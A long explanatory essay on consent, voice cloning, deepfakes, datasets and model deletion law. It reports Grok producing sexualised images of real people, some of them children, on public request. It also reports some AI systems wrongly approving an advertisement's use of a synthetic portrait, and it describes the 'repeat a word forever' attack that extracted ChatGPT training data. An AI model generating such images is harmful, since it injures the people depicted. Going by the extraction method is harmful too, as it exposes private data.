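Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, received much clearer promises. Both took jobs through Fiverr, a website for freelancers, from anonymous customers who turned out to represent Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices by subscription. Lehrman's customer told him in 2020 that the recordings were for internal, academic research. When he asked for a guarantee, the customer replied, "The scripts will not be used for anything else". Sage's customer told her in 2019 that she was recording test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear the recordings. Lovo paid him $1,200 and her $400.

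In 2023 they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. Lovo was selling his voice under the name Kyle Snow and hers as Sally Coleman. After their lawyers complained, Lovo confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings but maintained that it had permission.

The actors sued, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. In Oetken (2025), *Opinion and Order*, the judge assumed the actors' allegations were true and decided which claims could go ahead. The actors have not yet won damages on any of them.

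| What Lovo allegedly did | Legal claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the recordings for purposes it had ruled out | Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| Trained its model on them | Copyright | Dismissed, but the actors could try again |
| Generated new speech in their voices | Copyright | Dismissed |
| Sold and advertised the cloned voices | New York Civil Rights Law | Goes ahead |
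| Sold and advertised the cloned voices | Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Played Sage's actual recording to investors and online | Copyright | Goes ahead |
| Told customers they had full commercial rights | New York consumer law | Goes ahead |

The contract claim depended on whether Fiverr's standard terms or the messages governed. The standard terms let the buyer of a voice-over use it "forever and for any purpose except for commercials" and similar broadcasts, which on its own might cover training a model. But Oetken found it plausible that the messages overrode those terms, and that neither academic research nor testing radio scripts includes building a commercial AI product. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, takes the case as a reminder that failing to contract properly with non-employees is hazardous.

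New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade. Lovo argued that the law did not cover voice clones, because the state had passed a separate law on digital replicas of the dead. Judge Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" of a living person, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. Giving the clones the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman did not help Lovo either, since the law protects a person's identity and listeners could still recognise the voices.

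Generation also affected the time limit for suing. The actors had one year from first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material long before that period. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and a cloned voice keeps producing new recordings, so the judge let the claim continue. A claim over an old photograph left unchanged on a website might have been too late.

The copyright claim over the clones failed because copyright in a sound recording protects the recorded sounds, and the US statute expressly allows another recording that imitates them, however closely. Under copyright, Sage could object to Lovo playing her own recording to investors, but not to new sentences in a matching voice. Copyright is therefore better suited to memorised recordings than to replicas. The claim about training failed because the actors never explained in their complaint what training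 is or which of their rights it infringed.

Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from. A voice can be such a sign, but Lehrman and Sage mainly sell their voices as the product itself. Oetken compared them with the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth's daughters could not use trademark law to stop a publisher from printing his photographs in a calendar, because the pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it. Oetken also worried that if a voice were a trademark, Lehrman could sue a new actor for speaking naturally if the two happened to sound alike.

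The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 with a fuller claim about training, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss that claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) shows that it filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, which halted the case before the judge ruled on the request. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed assets of $245,224, so even a complete victory might bring little to the class of voice actors whom Lehrman and Sage hope to represent.

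### A voice that may belong to someone else

David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, is suing Google over a male voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, because listeners thought the voice was his. Greene never recorded anything for Google. He alleges that the company trained on his broadcasts, but his complaint, quoted in the *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), adds that Google made the voice sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". Media Confidential (2026) reports that Google denies this and says the voice comes from a professional actor it paid.

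Google tried to have a federal court treat the dispute as a copyright case. The court sent it back to California's state courts because the claims concern the misuse of Greene's personal attributes, according to *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit*, an account by his lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner. In October 2026 a state judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint contains no valid claim (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*), but the facts remain in dispute.

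Both men's accounts of the voice could be true, because one person can consent to the recording and listeners can still recognise another. The actor cannot waive Greene's claim by giving permission, but Greene cannot stop him from using his natural voice. American courts faced this problem long before AI. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency, which she had turned down, hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The court objected to deliberate imitation of a distinctive and widely known voice to sell something, not to two people sounding alike. By that standard, Greene needs to show more than a resemblance, but he does not need to show that Google trained on recordings of him.

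### Laws that require permission for the replica itself

Lehrman and Sage could rely on explicit promises. Potter's difficulty was a contract that apparently allowed more than she realised, and California's AB 2602 addresses contracts of that kind. Since January 2025 it has made a clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable, for new performances by a digital replica, if three things are true:

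- the clause lets the replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses;
- neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the replica terms for the person.

The law therefore still enforces some vague clauses. An actor whose lawyer negotiates clearly stated terms can permit almost anything, and a vague clause also survives if the uses fit the contract and the basic character of the original recording. This is a sensible compromise between banning open-ended consent and accepting any signature, because it requires either a clear description or competent advice. It is unclear, however, what counts as "reasonably specific". Surely "announcements on ScotRail trains" would qualify and "AI purposes" would not, but a court would have to decide about "public information services".

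New York adopted nearly the same rule, also effective from January 2025. Another New York law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose that they have used a "synthetic performer", but it covers only invented people. Ren (2026) points out in *Consent as Continuing Governance* that this excludes synthetic images of recognisable real people. Disclosure would not amount to permission anyway, since labelling Iona as artificial would not have answered Potter's complaint.

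Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people against strangers as well as employers. It gives everyone a property right in their voice, which covers simulations that listeners can readily attribute to them. People can be liable for knowingly making an unauthorised replica available to the public, and companies for supplying a tool whose main purpose is to produce such replicas. The rule on tools would probably not cover a general speech model with many ordinary uses.

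The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in both houses of Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right throughout the United States. A licence for a replica of a living person would have to be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the uses, and an adult's licence could last no more than ten years. The time limit matters because a replica can still be in use after the person's career has ended or their opinions have changed. None of these measures makes permission to train enough to authorise a replica.

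### How performers' unions divide the permission

SAG-AFTRA, the main union of American screen actors, has negotiated separate permissions for work that a single release form might once have covered. Under its 2023 agreement with the film and television studios, a studio that hired an actor for a role still needed the actor's consent to make a digital replica, with a reasonably specific description of the use. It had to ask again before using the replica in another production. The union's 2025 agreement with video game companies also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so that companies can't use their voices for new work while they are refusing to work.

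The union also made agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, in 2024. Narrativ makes synthetic voices for audio advertising, and its agreement lets performers approve each advertisement and set their own price above the union minimum. An actor can therefore agree to the recording and the replica but refuse a particular script. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt how far such agreements can protect performers. Enforcement is one reason for doubt, since an actor can refuse an advertisement only if the company asks.

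Training is the least settled part. It can mean training a model to replicate one actor, which these agreements treat much like making the replica itself, or training a general model on thousands of performances. The 2023 studio agreement gave performers no comparable veto over general training and left much of that subject for later talks. Studios had less reason to resist a consent requirement for replicas, because they must identify a particular actor to make one and can ask at that point. For a general model, they would have to ask everyone who appears in the archive.

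### One voice among thousands

Developers of general models can argue that asking everyone for permission to generate outputs would be pointless. If ten thousand people supply recordings, the finished voice may sound like none of them. Nobody hearing such a voice would think of Marta. It gives no false impression of her and reveals nothing about her, so she has no claim to waive. If she allowed the training, the developer doesn't need her permission again to generate it.

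The law mostly supports this argument. Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch, and the actors in that case alleged that their clones were not blends of many speakers. In May 2026, journalists and audiobook narrators sued Google in Illinois over training on their voices. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google makes the related argument that they have not alleged facts showing that it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognise.

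However, the training may have lacked permission even if the model produces no recognisable output. The Illinois narrators rely on a state law that requires companies to notify people and obtain a written release before collecting their voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a speaker. Collecting voiceprints without taking these steps would break the law even if the model never generated speech. In another case under the same law, *Delgado v. Meta*, a federal court refused to rule for Meta before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the case that companies run a legal risk if they process voice data in ways that could identify people, even if they never use it to identify anyone.

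The number of speakers is also a poor guide to whether anyone is recognisable. Lovo said it had used thousands of voices to create its generator, yet its customers could select the voice called Kyle Snow and get Lehrman's. Many speech models store a separate set of numbers for each labelled speaker, and choosing that set reproduces the speaker's voice. A developer can delete these sets before release, but an unusual voice may still be recognisable. If Marta is the only woman in the data with her accent and her pattern of slurring, a user who asks for that combination might get something close to her voice. To check, the developer could compare the model's output with each training voice using speaker recognition software, and ask people who know the most distinctive speakers to listen.

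Actors whose recordings train a synthetic voice can lose work to it even if it resembles none of them. Potter complained that she was competing with a robotic version of herself, but she might have lost the same job to a cheap, anonymous synthetic voice. That risk is a good reason for actors to bargain over payment, or refuse, when a company asks to train on their recordings, but it does not give each of them a claim over every sentence the model later generates.

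The argument fails completely for models that can clone a new voice from a short clip. Even if none of the training speakers can be recognised, the person in the clip can be, and other people's permission cannot replace hers. Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed for the Illinois narrators, cites Google's voice-cloning products as evidence that the company could have complied with the law. For one of them, Chirp 3 Instant Custom Voice, Google requires a recording in which the speaker consents to the creation of a synthetic voice. This requirement gets consent from the right person at the right time, but it doesn't settle what the voice may be used to say.

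## Does permission to make a likeness cover publishing it?

Suppose Marta lets her speech therapist make a short video in which a computer-made version of her speaks clearly, so that she can study how her mouth should move. The therapist then posts the video on the clinic's website, where her former colleagues can find out that she had a stroke. On the waiver account of consent, Marta gave up her claim against the making of the video but kept her claim against its publication. If she had agreed to appear in an advertisement for the clinic, she would have given up both claims, because an advertisement has no use until it is published.

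The clinic can delete the video, and other websites can remove any copies they know about. A developer may also publish its training dataset or the model's weights (parameters), and these releases are harder to reverse. The publisher of a dataset can stop offering it and ask earlier recipients to delete their copies, if it knows who they are. But someone who has downloaded the weights can keep making new videos of Marta in private, and the developer cannot stop them.

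### Is the wrong in making or in sharing?

Making a sexual deepfake and sharing it can each be wrong without the other. If a couple make an AI-generated nude of one of them for fun, and the other posts it after they separate, only the posting was wrong. If a man generates sexual pictures of a colleague and never shares them, most people would still say he has wronged her.

It is hard to explain why making a private deepfake is wrong. Most people tolerate a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance, and a private deepfake seems to differ only in being more vivid. The philosopher Carl Öhman (2020) calls this the "pervert's dilemma". He answers that the wrong becomes visible only in the practice as a whole, which overwhelmingly targets women and helps to degrade them. A simpler answer is that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, can leak if someone steals the laptop. The file also gives the man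 power over his colleague that she doesn't know about, which is a wrong on the non-domination view even if he never uses it.

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States to imagine deepfakes of themselves. The 18 vignettes varied who made the deepfake, what it showed and why. Across all the vignettes, sexual and non-sexual, respondents judged creating the deepfake unacceptable in 89.5% of cases and sharing it unacceptable in about 94%. They objected most to depictions of sexual acts. Most of the objection therefore applied to creating the deepfake, before any sharing. The gap between the two figures is small partly because so few respondents accepted creation that the figure for sharing could not be much higher.

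Only 53% of answers condemned seeking out such a deepfake, which is odd, since demand from viewers is one reason people make them. Some respondents may have imagined someone who had heard about a deepfake and was curious. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people and found that respondents in every country, especially women, considered such images harmful. Of those surveyed, 2.2% said they had been victims. The true figure is probably higher, because people have no way of knowing about pictures that somebody made but never shared.

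### Grok's public replies

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how a user used to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. Grok, xAI's chatbot, combines the last two steps because it replies publicly on the social network X. If Marta posts a holiday photograph there, a stranger can reply with an instruction to Grok, and Grok can post the altered picture in the same thread.

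*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media that Grok would publicly produce images of women with their clothes removed. The practice became much more common after xAI introduced new image-editing features in December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some of children.

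Musk at first treated it as a joke. Masnick (2026) reports in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that Musk had Grok put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect". He later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical measures to stop users editing real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

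Grok continued to produce sexualised images of real people after these measures. Fontana and colleagues sampled two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In about 50,000 of them, Grok had generated an image that the researchers could still retrieve. They confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05%, in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The researchers had no comparable sample from before January, so they cannot say whether the rate had fallen, and they did not study private use of Grok.

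About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. The researchers' software classed nearly a quarter of those targeted as private individuals, though it identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so banning repeat offenders would have prevented many cases even without a better filter.

Many of the people targeted had published the original photographs themselves. Posting a photograph on X invites strangers to look at it, and perhaps to mock it, but it is not evidence that the person meant to let them digitally undress her. On Dougherty's account of consent, a user would need strong evidence that she did, because so much is at stake for her. Musk's amusement at his own picture doesn't change this, because he can waive only his own claim.

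By July 2026 several people were suing xAI over such images, and police had arrested some users for making sexual images of children. Masnick reports that xAI had also sued one of its users.

### Laws on asking, making and publishing

In the Grok case, a user asked for a picture, a model made it, an account published it, and a company supplied the tool. The law can treat these acts separately, and laws differ in which ones they target.

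| Law | What it targets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing sexual images without consent, or threatening to; platforms that fail to remove them | Criminal part in force since May 2025, removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
| England and Wales, 2025 offences | Making sexual deepfakes of adults, or asking for them | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| England and Wales, later offences | Making or supplying tools for producing them | Police guidance issued in October 2026 |
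| EU directive on violence against women | Making sexual deepfakes and then publishing them | Member states must implement it by June 2027 |
| EU AI Act amendment | "Nudification" tools | Reported start in December 2026 |
| Danish proposal on likeness | Publishing realistic imitations of anyone, sexual or not | Planned start was 31 March 2026 |

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) states that a person's consent to the creation of an intimate image does not establish consent to its publication, and neither does the person's having shown it to someone else. Knowingly publishing a realistic sexual deepfake of an adult can bring up to two years in prison if the person depicted did not consent and the publication harmed them or was meant to. There are exceptions, such as for matters of public concern. Making a deepfake and keeping it is not an offence under the Act.

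Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC (2026) enforces this duty and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen companies the day after enforcement began, and that prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the law's criminal provisions. It also notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. A cropped copy presumably doesn't count as identical, and victims have to find an image before they can report it.

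A deadline was badly needed, though. In an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, X promptly removed images that researchers reported as copyright infringement, but in three weeks it removed none that they reported as non-consensual nudity. The new duty gives people shown in an image some of the power that copyright owners already had to get it removed.

The US Act applies only partly to the Grok case. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a picture of Marta in a bunny suit would usually fall outside it. Fontana and colleagues found a change into a sexualised outfit in 54% of the cases they confirmed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the statute doesn't define "publish", so a court may have to decide whether the publisher was the user who typed the instruction or the company whose account posted the picture.

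The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult unless the person consents or the maker reasonably believes they do, whether or not the maker intends to share it. Editing an existing photograph is not an offence under the Act if the result shows nothing more intimate than the original. General consent is enough if it covers the particular act, so the open-ended consent that some philosophers distrust can be legally valid.

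Asking for a deepfake is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. Under the Act, consent to asking a particular person does not cover posting a request that anyone can answer. Because the Act refers to requests addressed or available to "persons", there is some doubt whether the offence covers a prompt that someone types privately into a chatbot that refuses it. Reasonable excuse is a defence to both offences.

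These offences were enacted months before they took effect. In *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images* (2026), Davies-Jones told a parliamentary committee on 15 January that she had signed the regulations to bring them into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the Grok controversy.

A law against making a likeness lets the police act before the picture spreads, and the victim does not have to prove harm. But private files are hard to detect without intrusive searches, while publication leaves evidence that anyone can report. Publication laws may still deter less than legislators hope. Fontana and colleagues report that Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined three forums where people make deepfake pornography and found that new US regulation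 had not suppressed the activity.

Some legislators have therefore targeted the tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the later British offences, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the EU's amendment bans nudifier applications. These tools are hard to single out, because an editor that can change the colour of a dress may also be able to remove the dress. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block it as unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) agrees with xAI and considers the law far too broad, though he wants society to shun such apps.

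### Faces from Flickr

Datasets raise the question of whose permission counts. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released about 100 million photographs and videos that Flickr users had uploaded under Creative Commons licences. These standard licences let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. In January 2019 IBM selected about a million pictures of faces from this collection and added measurements of facial features and estimates of age and gender. It offered the resulting dataset, Diversity in Faces, to researchers who applied. IBM hoped to make face recognition fairer, because existing systems made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

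NBC News reported in March 2019 that neither the photographers nor the people in the pictures had been told. One photographer, who had more than 700 pictures in the dataset, said none of his subjects had known. IBM offered to remove pictures on request but did not publish a list of those it had used, so few people could know whether to ask. Removing a picture also did not delete the copies researchers already had.

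The licences did permit copying, but the permission came from the copyright holder, who is usually the photographer. If a friend photographs Marta at a party and uploads the picture under an open licence, he waives his own claim against copying, but he cannot waive Marta's claim against a company measuring her face. The current Creative Commons licence doesn't license privacy or publicity rights, though someone who uploads a self-portrait under it agrees not to assert her own as far as the licensed use requires.

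The same confusion arose earlier, in 2007, when Virgin Mobile's Australian company used a Flickr photograph of Alison Chang, a Texan teenager, in an advertisement that made fun of her. Her youth counsellor had taken the picture and uploaded it under a licence that allowed commercial use. Her family sued, but a Texas court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction over the Australian company and never ruled on her consent.

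AI systems can make this mistake too. Ren gave five of them a picture of himself and a request from a fictional company to use it in an advertisement. The instructions required the subject's authorisation, and none was on record. Without further information, the systems never allowed the use in 29 valid runs. They allowed it in 5 of 30 runs when Ren added a record of the image's origin, and in 8 of 30 when that record also named the company as the file's copyright holder. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance. All 13 mistakes involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren, so some systems apparently treated a synthetic picture of a real person as if using it didn't require his permission.

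Withdrawing a dataset often does little to stop its use. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about ten million pictures of some 100,000 people. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found that researchers kept using copies of it and datasets derived from it. IBM at least had a list of applicants to write to, which the publisher of an unrestricted download would not have.

### Releasing the weights

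A company that keeps its model on its own servers sees every request. It can refuse some, ban users, install a better filter or shut the model down. Once it releases the weights, users can run the model on their own computers and delete the company's filter. The licence may forbid sexual deepfakes, and a court could enforce it against a known offender, but the company has no way of finding out who the offenders are.

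Users can also teach the model a new face. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's large tables of numbers, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same size as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows hold 16,000 between them. Training so few numbers can require only a couple of dozen photographs and an ordinary gaming computer. The result is a small file that makes the model draw one particular person, and people can share it separately from the model.

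In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of this general kind, mostly on the website Civitai. Nearly all those that depicted real people targeted women. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, but the ban does not remove copies that users have already downloaded. Such files go beyond anything the people in the original training data agreed to, and the people they depict may never have been in that data.

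Open models are only part of the problem. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), open-source face-swapping software has existed since 2017 and supports nearly 200 nudifying programs. The tools listed in *It Takes a Forum* (2026) include both commercial models on companies' servers and open models on users' own machines. Companies can enforce limits on the models they host, but this helps only if they do it. xAI hosted Grok, for example, and could have stopped it at any time.

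There is also a strong case for releasing weights. Outside researchers can test an open model for memorised personal data without trusting its developer. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so that patients' records never reach a technology company. Fontana and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5, to sort the Grok pictures, so they did not have to send sexualised images of real people to another company. And a patient who speaks through a copy of her own voice can keep using an open model after its developer goes bankrupt, as Lovo did.

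Supporters of release also argue that a new model should be judged against the tools people already have. If anyone can already make a convincing deepfake, they say, one more open model does little extra harm. This argument is weaker for a model that is clearly better or easier to use than existing ones, and a series of releases can do a lot of damage even if each adds only a little.

Developers can decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights. Marta's hospital could test a model that transcribes slurred speech for memorised passages and then publish its weights, since the model cannot speak in her voice. It could keep the voice generator on its own server, much as NIH restricts models trained on its genomic data. Patients elsewhere could use the transcription model, and the hospital could still switch off the generator if Marta changed her mind.

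## What happens to a trained model when consent was missing or is withdrawn?

Whether Marta can make the hospital switch off a model depends largely on whether the model is personal data. If it is, storing and running it are uses of her data, and each needs a legal basis. If it isn't, the GDPR applies to her recordings and to the training, but generally not to what the hospital does with the finished model.

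### Is a trained model personal data?

EDPB Opinion 28/2024 gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic that person. Such a model cannot be anonymous because it is designed to supply information about someone in its training data, so a model that mimics Marta's voice is her personal data.

Other models, such as one that transcribes slurred speech, have to pass a two-part test. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both parts must hold for every person in the training data, so a model fails if a stranger could realistically recover one person's address. A regulator has to consider every means that the developer or others, including people who were never supposed to have access, are reasonably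 likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

The number of users also matters. If a prompt brings out Marta's address with probability p each time, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 2% over twenty tries and about 63% over a thousand. This is one reason the same model might pass when a few engineers use it internally but fail when anyone can download it.

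The developer has to document all this, and a regulator that cannot confirm the claim of anonymity may find that the developer has broken its duty to show compliance. Tests help only up to a point, because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. ChatGPT had seemed to reveal little of its training data under earlier attacks. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce passages from its training data instead. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing real people's contact details.

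Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because it keeps numerical relations between tokens, which are often only fragments of words, and none of these identifies anybody. On this view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model. If a developer broke the law in training the model, that would not make it unlawful for someone else to use it.

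The argument that a model holds only fragments is weak. A compressed audio file holds only numbers from which software can rebuild the words, yet a compressed recording of Marta is clearly personal data. The EDPB makes a similar point about information that only a machine can read. Hamburg argued more convincingly that attacks on models often take disproportionate effort. That may be true of many models, but it justifies testing each model rather than exempting all of them.

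Measurements suggest that the answer varies greatly even within a single model. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue it word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, but the tested models had memorised far less of most books. Harry Potter is copied all over the web, unlike Marta's address, so these results are weak evidence about her own risk. But they show that parameters can hold long passages intact, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's general claim.

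France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, accepts that some models are anonymous. If a model has memorised personal data and falls under the GDPR, the CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) requires the model's provider to inform the people concerned. The CNIL also recommends explaining the risk of extraction and giving people a way to report a leak.

### When the training was unlawful

Suppose the engineers trained the transcription model on Marta's recordings without her consent or any other legal basis. A regulator can fine the hospital, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the hospital to erase those recordings. If erasing only those recordings isn't possible, the EDPB accepts that a regulator may order the hospital to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. Retraining the model without the recordings may be enough to avoid such an order.

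The EDPB separately considers how unlawful training affects later use of a model, and it distinguishes three scenarios. In the first, the model still contains personal data and the hospital that trained it also uses it. According to the EDPB, whether the unlawful training makes this use unlawful depends on the facts of the case. If the hospital relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it when its interest is weighed against those of the patients, partly because patients would not expect the hospital to keep using a model it had trained unlawfully.

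In the second scenario, the model still contains personal data but another organisation uses it, such as a chain of clinics that bought it. The clinics are responsible for their own use and cannot assume that the hospital acted lawfully. They should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the check must be. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that those systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat such a declaration as conclusive. A clinic that ignores a published ruling against the hospital would find it hard to defend its own use of the model.

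In the third scenario, the hospital makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If the hospital can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The GDPR still protects personal data that users feed into the model, such as a new patient's speech, but the EDPB does not think the unlawful training makes processing that data unlawful.

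A developer could try to launder data by taking millions of recordings without asking, training on them, making sure that nothing can be extracted, and then selling the result. The EDPB partly prevents this, because regulators keep their powers over the original training and the anonymisation. They can still fine the developer or order it to erase the model. Some countries may be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italian law forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

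So anonymisation protects a later user more than it protects the developer, which seems right for confidentiality. If nobody can get anything about Marta out of the model, a clinic that runs it reveals nothing about her. But if she had a claim against anyone who used her voice as raw material, anonymising the model afterwards does not satisfy it. Someone who borrows a car without asking and returns it undamaged has still taken it. Unless a regulator takes the model away, the developer also keeps a working product that it could not have lawfully built in the same way.

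### Model deletion orders in the United States

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, depends on where the model came from, not on whether anyone can extract personal data from it. According to Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

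The remedy became well known through the case of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. But it was on by default for most users, and they could not turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete those pictures and the models it had developed from users' photos and videos. Mintz reports that it had ninety days to destroy the models.

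Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this a "course correction". According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, earlier settlements over similar conduct, including one with Google and YouTube, had let companies keep what they built from the data. Everalbum could not keep the "fruits" of its alleged conduct, and would have had to destroy its models even if it had made them perfectly anonymous. This is the opposite of the EDPB's third scenario, at least for the company that trained the models.

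In 2022 the FTC extended the remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's personal information without parental permission, and that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* points out that, unlike a fine, such deletion stops a company from benefiting from the data in future.

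The Kurbo order made an exception for data that a parent later agreed to let the companies keep. On philosophers' accounts of consent, this later agreement could only allow the companies to hold the data from then on. It could not make the original collection permissible, because they had already acted without consent. The order treated later agreement in much the same way, since the companies paid the penalty whether or not parents agreed.

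Model deletion became more important to the FTC because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not use its usual route to the federal courts to make companies repay money. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) reports that the agency under President Biden then signalled that it would rely more on remedies such as deletion, which can cost a company more than repayment would. European regulators need deletion less as a deterrent because they can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

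The agency's priorities have since changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration, so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation, and to review its past orders (Holland & Knight, 2026). Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* notes a declining focus on the use of personal information to train models. On 30 March 2026 Mark Meador, a current commissioner, told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among the "more extreme measures", though all options remained open. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported his remarks on the day the agency published its settlement with OkCupid.

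### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the image recognition startup Clarifai, emailed one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid. He wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data" for Clarifai's work, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, but the two companies did no business with each other.

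OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million of its users' photographs, along with each user's demographic and location information. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that Clarifai neither paid for the data nor provided any service in return, and that no contract limited how it could use them. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and companies in the same group. OkCupid promised to tell users before sharing their information with anyone else and to let them opt out, but it did neither.

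The *New York Times* revealed the transfer in 2019. The FTC alleges that OkCupid and companies in Match Group, which had bought the site in 2011, responded with a misleading statement. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. The FTC opened an investigation, and in May 2022 it went to court to make Match hand over documents (Biometric Update, *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*). The FTC won that dispute.

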